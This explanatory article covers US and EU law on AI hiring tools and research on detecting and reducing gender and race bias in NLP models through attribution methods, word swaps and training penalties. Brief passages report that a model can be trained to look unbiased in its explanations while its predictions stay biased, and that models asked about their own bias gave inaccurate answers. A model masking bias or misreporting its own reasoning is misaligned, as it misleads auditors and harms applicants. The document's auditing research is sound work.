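Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to fears of overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, notes that the new law drops this duty and leaves the matter to existing state discrimination law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law also replaces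 the old requirements to manage risks and assess impacts with requirements to provide notices and explanations.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires only a limited explanation. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision, such as one about a job. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role. It must also tell her how to request further details, such as the system's developer and the categories and sources of her personal data. The law does not entitle her to know which factors lowered her score. The employer could apparently describe the decision by writing only that it had not invited her to an interview, that software had scored her application and that the recruiter had relied on the score.

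Under another provision, a rejected applicant can ask a person to reconsider the decision, and that person must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer may therefore learn about "women's" without the applicant being told. The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It may also decide for itself to withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. In the EU, an authority or court would make that decision.

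The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and these could strengthen the law. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the attorney general's draft of 6 October. It would require employers to name the sources of an applicant's data and to disclose her final score when she asks for her data. It would also presume that a system influenced a decision if the recruiter saw the output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. He describes the trigger fairly, but the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and the employer is the party that has such evidence. Around the time of the public hearing on 26 October, consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation,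 asked for stronger rules.

A lawsuit makes enforcement somewhat uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law. A new law has replaced that one, and the draft rules keep the new law's start date. The attorney general has said he will first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", so employers have reason to expect lenient enforcement, but not to expect none. Only he can enforce these duties, so the applicant cannot sue over a missing notice.

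California's rules cover fewer decisions than Colorado's but give people more information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data. They also apply only if software makes the decision without human involvement. They don't cover an employer whose recruiter knows how to interpret the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An applicant the rules do cover can learn how the system processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

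She can generally also opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person. An exception applies to systems that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception therefore also needs evidence that the system does not unlawfully discriminate, which a well-written explanation does not provide.

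### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Discrimination law in both the United States and the EU covers two kinds of conduct. One is treating people worse because of a protected characteristic (disparate treatment in the US, direct discrimination in the EU). The other is using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification (disparate impact in the US, indirect discrimination in the EU).

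A model that took the applicant's sex as an input and subtracted 0.9 from a woman's score would be an obvious case of unequal treatment. Penalizing the word "women's" is a little less obvious, because a man who coaches a women's team might write it too. In the United States, disparate treatment also involves intent, and a model has none, so the applicant would have to show intent by the people who made the model or kept using it. This would be much easier if the employer had seen the −0.9 and kept using the model anyway.

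Discrimination under EU law does not require a hostile motive. The Court of Justice also treats some criteria as equivalent to sex. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, since only women could be refused for that reason. The word "women's" does not correspond as exactly to sex, so a European court might treat penalising it as indirect discrimination. The employer could then justify the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct sex discrimination in hiring has only narrow exceptions, such as casting a woman to play a woman.

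The American law on disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements less often, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

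Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim now goes through three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less discriminatory effect.

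An applicant normally has to identify the practice that causes the harm, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the process as a whole. This exception looks useful against a neural network, because nobody can point to a separate rule for "softball" in it.

### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978, four federal agencies published guidelines that give a rough test for the first stage. The test divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. A result below four-fifths, or 80%, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

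| | Applicants | Invited | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Women | 400 | 84 | 21% |

The ratio is 21 / 30, or 70%, so the model fails. To reach 80%, the employer would have had to invite 24% of the women, or 96 instead of 84. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if men and women had the same probability of an invitation, a gap this large would appear less than once in 500 samples of this size.

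The guideline works badly when numbers are small or invitation rates are high. If an employer invites three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 67%, but inviting one more woman would remove the gap entirely. If it invites 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is 83% and the model passes, although it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. The guidelines allow for both problems, since agencies can disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and can act on a higher one if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

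An employer whose model fails the test can still defend it at the second stage, so failing does not by itself mean the employer has broken the law. Passing the test does not protect an employer that treats an individual woman worse because of her sex.

### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

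Other agencies moved to remove disparate impact from their own regulations. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. In December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026, the housing department proposed removing it from its rules under the Fair Housing Act.

A president cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII still contains the three stages. The main change for an employer is who is likely to bring a case. Private claimants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants over 40 allege that Workday's screening software disadvantages older people. A federal court in California allowed them to proceed as a group in May 2025, a month after the executive order. Their claim relies on the separate federal law against age discrimination, but it concerns the same kind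 of model that the invented employer uses.

State and local laws also remain in force. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whatever the employer intended. Under California's civil-rights rules, which have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or lack of testing, is relevant evidence in a dispute. New York City goes further by requiring employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish selection rates and ratios by sex and by race, although it sets no pass mark.

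Colorado law no longer imposes a special duty to prevent discrimination by AI systems, but the state's new law affects who pays when a system discriminates. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the developer and the company using the system share liability under the state's discrimination law according to fault, and that the developer is liable only if the company used the system as intended. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a contract cannot make either one pay for the other's own discrimination.

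### The evidence that each demand needs

The reasons an employer gives for a decision have to be factors that affected it. To check this, the employer needs the application as the model received it, the version of the model that scored it and a test of whether the stated factors made a difference. If the employer has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the old version, it can no longer run that test. Colorado's law requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to prove compliance, and mentions version identifiers as an example.

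A claim of unequal treatment can begin with the same evidence, since the −0.9 for "women's" is suspicious even though it explains only one prediction. Disparate impact, by contrast, concerns outcomes across groups. In a repaired model where only the word "managed" counts, applicants who write it get a 71% chance and an invitation, while the rest get 43% and a rejection. If 40% of men and 25% of women write the word, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 63%, far below four-fifths.

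No explanation of a single prediction would show this. Every rejected woman would receive the same faithful explanation as every rejected man, which is that the word "managed" is missing. Collecting 10,000 such explanations would help only if the employer also knew each applicant's sex, and then it could count the invitations for each sex without the explanations.

The later stages of the claim also need evidence from outside the model. To defend the use of the word "managed", the employer would have to show that people who write it do the job better. That is doubtful, because the model also rewards applicants who "managed to finish" a degree. The applicant could reply that a model with a separate number for "managed to" would choose equally good people and reject fewer women. Explanations could help her lawyer think of that alternative, but to show that it works, she would need data on how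 people hired under each rule had performed.

### Using sex and race data to test or repair a model

To count invitations by group, the employer must know which group each applicant belongs to, but the law limits what employers may record. In the EU, the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly include race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. An employer can therefore compare men and women under the ordinary rules on personal data, but needs a special legal basis to compare applicants by race.

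Regulation 2026/1744 broadened that basis. The AI Act previously allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, in force since July 2026, extends this to providers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, such as the employer. The employer may use the data only if no alternative, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work. It has to secure the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias and record why it needed them. Article 4a does not require employers that only use a system to look for bias.

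These conditions are easier to meet for some tests than for others. An employer can edit invented applications to see whether the word "women's" or a name changes the score, so it would struggle to justify collecting anyone's race for that test. It has a stronger case when calculating selection rates, because they describe the people who really applied. But Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which seems to make it difficult for an employer to have an outside auditor calculate the rates.

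In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions for mortgages and some self-testing. A lender that wants to check its model for discrimination therefore often has to estimate race from names and addresses. Employers face no such general ban, and many invite applicants to state their race and sex, then keep the answers from the people who make hiring decisions.

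Using the data to repair a model is legally riskier than using them to test it. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex. The employer could not add 0.9 to every woman's score, or invite women at 50% but men only at 60%. But it could set the model's weight for the word "women's" to zero, because the same rule would then apply to everyone who writes the word.

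The timing of a correction for bias also matters legally. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was race discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Under the same judgment, an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity while designing a test. It is unsettled how far this protects a developer who uses race data to train a model. But comparing several versions and choosing a fairer one before any real applicant has a score looks much safer than discarding a ranking after seeing who ranked highest.

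## Gender and race words: detecting and reducing their effect

The law gives an employer some freedom to correct a model before it scores any real applicant, but the employer has to know what to correct. The problem is easiest to find when the text names the protected characteristic, as the application does with "women's", because anyone who can run the model can change the word and see whether the score changes.

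### Swapping one word

Suppose the application instead mentioned a men's softball team, and the model's number for "men's" is 0. The total rises from 0.2 to 1.1, and the chance of an invitation rises from 55% to 75%. Individual unfairness is how much a prediction changes when only the social group mentioned in the text changes, so here it is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20.

The occlusion score for "women's" was also 20 points. The two figures match because the model ignores "men's", so replacing "women's" with "men's" has the same effect as deleting it. They would differ if the model gave "men's" any weight.

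| Number for "women's" | Number for "men's" | Occlusion score of "women's" (points) | Chance with "women's" | Chance with "men's" | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0 | −20 | 55% | 75% | 0.20 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | −20 | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | −8 | 67% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 0 | +0.9 | 0 | 75% | 88% | 0.13 |

An attribution score that compares a word with its absence can mislead about unfairness, which is a difference in how the model treats groups. The score for "women's" reveals unfairness reliably only if the model treats "men's" much like no word at all. A model that subtracts 0.9 for either word gives "women's" an alarming score, even though it treats the women's and men's versions of an application alike. If a model instead ignores "women's" and rewards "men's", it is unfair, but an explanation of a woman's application would show nothing wrong.

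Word swaps have limits too. Individual unfairness doesn't show which group the model favours, so an auditor should record that as well. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models with names that suggest an applicant's race or sex, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. Some swaps also change the right answer. If someone replaces "black" with "white" in a comment about the history of slavery, the comment may become false or offensive, and a model that scores it differently is not necessarily biased.

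### Flagging biased predictions in online comments

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (*Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, 2025) tested on a large scale whether attribution scores can replace word swaps. They used Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two collections of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. They kept comments that mentioned one group by race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and left out insulting references to groups, because these are a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

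They trained BERT and RoBERTa on such comments and prompted three newer models, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each comment was toxic. They excluded models that reason before answering, because the explanations attributed those models' judgments mostly to the reasoning text rather than the comment.

For each comment they calculated

individual unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |,

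where f(x) is the probability of the label that the model chose, and the average runs over copies x′ in which words for each other group replace the original ones. If a comment about Muslims is 70% likely to be toxic, the Christian version 40% and the Jewish version 60%, the unfairness is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The formula takes the average first, so differences in opposite directions cancel. With 50% and 90% for the other two versions it would give zero, although the model treats all three groups differently. This can't happen with race or gender, which have only two groups in the study.

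Wang and colleagues also measured group fairness, meaning that a statistic such as the error rate is equal across groups. They calculated disparity by adding up each group's distance from the average. If a model misses 30% of toxic comments that mention black people and 20% of those that mention white people, the average is 25% and the disparity is 5 + 5 = 10 points. BERT's disparity for race on Civil Comments was 10.0 points. Its individual unfairness averaged 3.2 points for race, 1.3 for religion and 0.7 for gender.

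The explanations came from 16 variants of common attribution methods. Wang and colleagues reduced each explanation to a single number, the sensitive token reliance, which is the attribution score of the group word with the largest absolute score. If a comment contains "she" with a score of −0.5 and "her" with 0.2, its reliance is −0.5. They then checked how closely reliance varied with individual unfairness across comments.

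Gradient methods score each of the hundreds of numbers a model uses to represent a word, and some variants differ only in how they combine those scores. If two of the scores are +3 and −4, their mean is −0.5, which hides most of the effect, while their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 5. These are some of the results for race on Civil Comments, with each method's comprehensiveness. A correlation of 1 would mean that reliance tracked unfairness perfectly, and higher comprehensiveness is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

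| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.8 | 0.66 | 22.5 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 4.8 | 0.50 | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.8 | 0.06 | 11.4 | 0.06 |
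| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.7 | 0.45 | 14.2 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 6.0 | 0.21 | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| DecompX (divides the output among the words, layer by layer) | 16.1 | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can effectively detect biased predictions. This is reasonable for BERT, where a correlation of 0.66 accounts for roughly 44% of the variation in unfairness between comments, but overstated for the newer Qwen3-4B, where a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10%. SHAP, despite its popularity, was close to useless on Qwen3-4B.

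With a list of group words and their replacements, one can measure individual unfairness more simply and directly, using one or two extra runs of the model per comment. On Qwen3-4B, explaining one comment took 4.2 seconds with occlusion and 0.24 seconds with a gradient. Attribution scores are more useful when the list is incomplete. In one test, Wang and colleagues used only the scores of "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. They could detect bias almost as well as before.

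A small experiment suggests that explanations could help human auditors too. Six people looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw occlusion scores without signs, and at 0.34 when the scores had signs. The correlation was only 0.12 for the gradient method they found easiest to interpret. The experiment didn't measure how well people could spot bias from the comment and prediction alone, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

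### Why faithfulness scores do not predict bias detection

Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it detects bias, and they advise against using faithfulness results to choose a method for bias detection. On BERT, DecompX was the most faithful method by comprehensiveness, but it detected bias less well than attention, which scored much lower on that measure. On Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients looked more faithful than the gradient's L2 norm but detected almost no bias.

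They give two reasons. Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words in a text, but an auditor looking for bias needs correct scores only for the group words. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words, whereas individual unfairness measures the effect of replacing them.

Another reason is that comprehensiveness penalises an explanation for naming words that count against the prediction, such as "women's" in the job application. Occlusion without signs ranks these words as highly as the ones that support the prediction. On BERT, it had nearly the lowest comprehensiveness of all the methods but was the best at detecting bias. The result shows that a common test of faithfulness is a poor way to choose a method for detecting bias. An auditor still needs faithful explanations, because a group word's score has to reflect what the word does in the model.

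### Asking a language model whether it was biased

An employer might prefer to ask the model itself. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced each of its 4,000 answers. They also asked it to list the five words that had most influenced each answer, and counted the answer as biased if the list included a race word. They had GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judge the same answers in both ways. For comparison, they flagged the half of the answers in which race words had the largest gradients.

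| Method of flagging | Answers flagged | Average unfairness, flagged (points) | Average unfairness, not flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Largest gradients | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When Qwen3-4B had to answer yes or no on whether each answer was biased, the answers it labeled biased were less unfair than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed most of the unfair answers. Using gradients to flag half of the answers left almost no unfairness in the other half.

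Some of the gradients' success may come from how certain the model was. In the job model, an application with a total of 4 has a 98% chance of an invitation, and swapping "women's" for "men's" raises it only to 99%. At a total of 0.2, the same swap raises the chance by 20 percentage points. A method that picks out uncertain predictions would therefore find many of the unfair ones, even without any information about race words. Such a method would still be useful to an employer, because a swapped word can change the decision on a borderline application.

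### Choosing the fairer of two models

Attribution scores did not reliably show which of several models was fairest. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT, including six they had trained with bias-reduction methods, and four ways of prompting each newer model. They ranked the versions and prompting methods by how much they relied on group words, on average, in up to 500 comments, then measured individual unfairness on other comments.

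Measuring individual unfairness on the first set of comments was simpler than using any explanation method and worked better. For the prompted models, it put all four prompts in the right order every time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training or prompting a model differently also changes its attribution scores, so scores from different models are hard to compare. For example, a version of the job model that subtracts 0.9 for both "women's" and "men's" treats the two words equally, but it has a larger attribution score for "women's" than a version that subtracts 0.4 for "women's" and adds 0.4 for "men's". An employer who picked the version with the smaller score would get the unfair one.

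Group fairness was even harder to predict. Neither attribution scores nor the error gaps measured on the first set of comments ranked the models better than chance. So an employer can't assume that a small gap between men and women in a few hundred test applications will stay small.

### Penalising the attribution of group words

Attribution scores can also help change a model. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, to detect hate speech. The model learned to associate words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" with hate. It flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans because the sentence contained "black".

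Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get further from the correct labels. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty:

loss = prediction loss + α × Σ φ(w)².

The sum runs over the group words *w* in the text, φ(w) is the attribution score of *w*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can reduce the penalty only by shrinking these words' scores.

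In the job model, φ("women's") is −0.9, and its square is 0.81. If the recruiters rejected this applicant, the usual prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to rejection, which is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. If φ("women's") were zero, that probability would be only 25%, and the prediction loss would be 1.39. With α = 0.1, keeping φ("women's") at −0.9 gives a total loss of 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.88, which is less than 1.39, so the penalty is too weak to push it to zero. With α = 1, keeping it gives a total loss of 1.61, so setting it to zero gives a lower loss. Real training sums the loss over thousands of texts and can settle on a value in between.

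Kennedy and colleagues calculated φ by removing a group word many times while a language model varied the words around it, then averaging the effect. A penalty on this average discourages the classifier from treating "black" as hateful in itself, but still lets it learn that "black" can be part of a hateful sentence. They compared the penalty with deleting the group words from every text, and tested for false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles that mentioned the groups and that they assumed contained no hate speech.

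| Training | Hateful posts found | Flagged posts that were hateful | News articles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without changes | 66.8% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Group words deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 64.3% | 90.1% |

Deleting the words cut false alarms on news articles but made the model miss more hate speech. The strong penalty cut false alarms as much without missing more hate speech, though more of the Gab posts it flagged were harmless. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the code and only partly reproduced the gains. Their scores on the Gab posts were lower, although the weak penalty still raised accuracy on news articles from 70.5% to 74.6%. For a model trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had reported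 that the strong penalty raised this accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found that it fell from 91.9% to 90.9%.

Wang and colleagues applied penalties based on several attribution methods and chose α to balance accuracy against fairness. The penalties consistently reduced the gap between groups in how often the model missed toxic comments. With integrated gradients, for instance, BERT's gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the version they chose because it seemed to have the smallest accuracy gap between races turned out to have a larger one than the original model (3.3 points instead of 1.6). This fits their finding that group gaps on one set of comments don't predict gaps on another.

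A developer can also train the model on copies of the comments with the group words swapped, which requires no explanations. For race, this reduced BERT's individual unfairness from 3.6 to about 0.5 points, whereas penalizing the gradient multiplied by the input reduced it to 1.5. Combining the two reduced it to 0.001. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for the combination, and a model that gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of zero.

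Some newer methods reduce bias without retraining the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that finds the patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to race and gender, and neutralises them while the model runs. In simulated hiring, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% without the method and typically by less than 1% with it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a model may not have.

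Telling a model to be fair requires only a prompt, but the results are mixed. Telling Qwen3-4B not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race reduced its individual unfairness for race from 2.6 to 2.0 points. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), where applicants' names indicated their sex, an instruction to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of five models.

A penalty changes the explanation as well as the model, so a lower attribution score is weak evidence that the model has become fairer. Developers can train a model to look unbiased in explanations while its predictions still depend on group words. Wang and colleagues found that even the ordinary penalty made attention much worse at detecting the remaining bias, while occlusion worked about as well as before. A word swap avoids this problem because it tests the predictions directly.

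### A model that ignores group words can still be unfair

In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers often promise that explanations will improve fairness without specifying how. They searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found only a handful that used explanations to study social bias. Most of these concerned hate speech and explained just a few examples.

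Wang and colleagues have since supplied the missing measurements, but their results support one of Balkır and colleagues' main objections. Explanations show how a model reaches a prediction, whereas most fairness measures compare outcomes across groups. The usual check is whether a model uses words such as "she" or "black". At best, this check leads to a "colourblind" model, whose predictions don't depend on those words.

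After Wang and colleagues trained BERT on copies of comments with the race words swapped, it gave nearly the same answer whichever race a comment mentioned. Its individual unfairness for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But its mistakes became less evenly spread across races. The gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in harmless comments wrongly flagged grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points. This can happen because real comments about different groups differ in more than the group word. For the same reason, a job model that ignores "women's" may still respond to "softball".

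Whether a model should ignore group words also depends on the task. A hate-speech detector needs them to identify who is under attack, which is why deleting them made Kennedy and colleagues' model miss more hate speech. The case for ignoring "women's" in a job application is much stronger, because the word is not evidence of how well someone would do the job.

Balkır and colleagues also question the idea that bias is just another shortcut, which developers would remove anyway to make a model more reliable. Some occupations employ far more men than women, so a model that learns this has learned a stable pattern, not an accident of its training data. Removing the pattern may lower accuracy on past decisions, so someone has to decide, on moral or legal grounds, that the model must not use it.

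Balkır and colleagues note that explanations are less useful for finding a bias that nobody suspects, just as they were less useful for finding unsuspected shortcuts. Wang and colleagues' method has the same limit because it starts from a list of groups. It wouldn't reveal bias against people with disabilities unless someone had added words for disability to the list.

### Differences in explanations for men and women

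An auditor who relies on explanations also has to check whether they are equally good for every group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that, for models that use tabular data, some explanations matched the model's behaviour less well for disadvantaged groups.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* tested whether six attribution methods explain sentences about men and women equally well, using seven measures of how faithful, simple and stable the explanations were. Of 5,040 combinations of method, model, data, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders. In 54.8%, the difference was also large enough for the researchers to call it considerable, although statisticians usually call an effect at their threshold small.

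The differences persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch on sentence pairs that differed only in gender words, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause. But the models' task was to classify each sentence as being about a man or a woman, so the label always matched the gender. The explanations may therefore have differed because the models reach the two labels in different ways, which would happen even with labels unrelated to gender.

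Records of criminal defendants provide a better test, because the label was whether the person reoffended. On these records, 63% of the runs still showed a significant difference on the two standard deletion measures of faithfulness. Fewer than 40% did under the softer versions, which blank out parts of words. So the differences probably exist outside the artificial task too, but their size depends greatly on the measure.

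The sentence pairs came from *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2024), which rewrote sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books in male and female forms. Only words such as "she", "his" and "uncle" differ between the forms, so a correct explanation should highlight those words. When models had to identify the gender of a sentence's subject, most explanation methods gave those words less than a quarter of the total attribution score, and several did little better than random scores. For most methods, attribution scores also differed significantly between the male and female forms.

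These explanations may be better than the figures indicate. Wilming and colleagues count a word as important only if it carries information about gender in their data. But BERT may have learned from other texts to associate some professions with men. An explanation that highlighted a profession would then be wrong by this standard but faithful to the model, and it would be a useful warning to an auditor. Explanations were much better for a small network that they trained only on the balanced sentences, which is consistent with BERT having learned such associations elsewhere.

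*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that some attribution methods systematically favour certain words or positions in a text, whatever the text is about. A high score for "women's" could therefore partly reflect the word's position in the application. An auditor can check this by moving the sentence that contains the word and running the attribution method again.

The explanations that language models write for their own decisions can also differ between demographic groups. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, found differences in length, tone, vocabulary and hedging, and the differences in length were 5.9 times larger for Qwen3 32B than for Llama 3.3 70B. An employer that lets a model write its rejection letters could check for this by swapping "women's" for "men's" and comparing the letters as well as the scores.

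## Indirect gender and race signals

Suppose the employer makes the most obvious repair and sets the model's number for "women's" to zero. The applicant's total rises from 0.2 to 1.1, and her chance of an invitation is now 75%. An otherwise identical application that mentions baseball instead of softball has a total of 1.7 and a chance of 85%, because the model's number for "baseball" is 0. The attribution score of every gender word is now zero, and swapping "women's" for "men's" changes nothing. But if softball players are mostly women and baseball players mostly men, the 10-point difference still mainly disadvantages women.

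"Softball" is then a proxy, an input feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without being one itself. Nobody can tell from the model's numbers alone that a word is a proxy, because that depends on who writes it. The employer also needs to know the applicants' sex or find out from another source who plays softball.

A proxy with a small average effect can still change many decisions. Suppose all applications are alike except that 30% of women and 2% of men mention softball. The women's average chance is less than 3 points below the men's. But if the employer invites only people with at least an 80% chance, and mentioning softball puts applicants below that cutoff, the employer rejects 30% of the women and 2% of the men. The women's selection rate is then 71% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths guideline.

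### When a proxy is also a qualification

An employer hiring programmers can ignore softball and lose nothing, but management experience is harder to ignore if the job requires it. Suppose 60% of the men who apply have that experience but only 40% of the women. A model that gives 10 points for the experience and none otherwise treats equally experienced men and women alike, yet men average 6 points and women 4. If the model uses only this feature, the employer can close the gap only by giving no points for the experience or by scoring men and women with the same experience differently.

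He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for the numbers inside a model. In terms of the example, if the qualification is more common among men, three things cannot all be true of a score:

- Men and women have the same average overall.
- Men and women with the same qualification have the same average.
- Qualified people have a different average from unqualified people.

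If the second condition holds, the overall gap between men and women equals the difference in how common the qualification is between the two groups, multiplied by the difference between qualified and unqualified people's averages. In the example, that is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. So the gap is zero only if one of those differences is zero.

Sometimes the employer can split the feature, as with "managed" and "managed to". The *PopResume* dataset (2026), mentioned in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), supports this kind of analysis by separating group differences that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies. But a real qualification can also reflect earlier discrimination, for instance if women's previous employers rarely promoted them. An explanation can show how much the model relies on management experience, but not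 whether the employer should count it.

### Biographies without "he" and "she"

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of removing explicit gender words from real text. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each biography's first sentence named the person's occupation, and they trained three kinds of classifier to predict it from the remaining text.

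With the gender words left in, the simplest classifier, which only records which words a text contains, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would therefore find an even higher proportion of men than in the profession itself. Across occupations, the rarer gender was generally at a disadvantage.

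De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" and trained the classifiers again. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank. But for the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. Other classifiers could still predict a person's gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, in a sample where chance was 50%.

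The words that helped most with this guess included "women", "husband", "mother" and "female". Some of these are direct signals of gender, and a longer deletion list would have caught them. But so many words correlated with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it would not be feasible to delete them all.

The fact that gender can be guessed from a text does not prove that the occupation classifier relies on proxies for gender. Male and female surgeons may specialise in different operations, and the classifier may be less accurate on the specialities more common among women. Its results would still be worse for women, but the remedy would be to add biographies from those specialities rather than remove gender signals.

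### Fairer models and better explanations

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, used 10,000 of these biographies, from five medical occupations, to test whether making a model fairer also improves its explanations, and vice versa. They trained RoBERTa with five methods meant to make it fairer and three that make it predict from only a few words that it selects.

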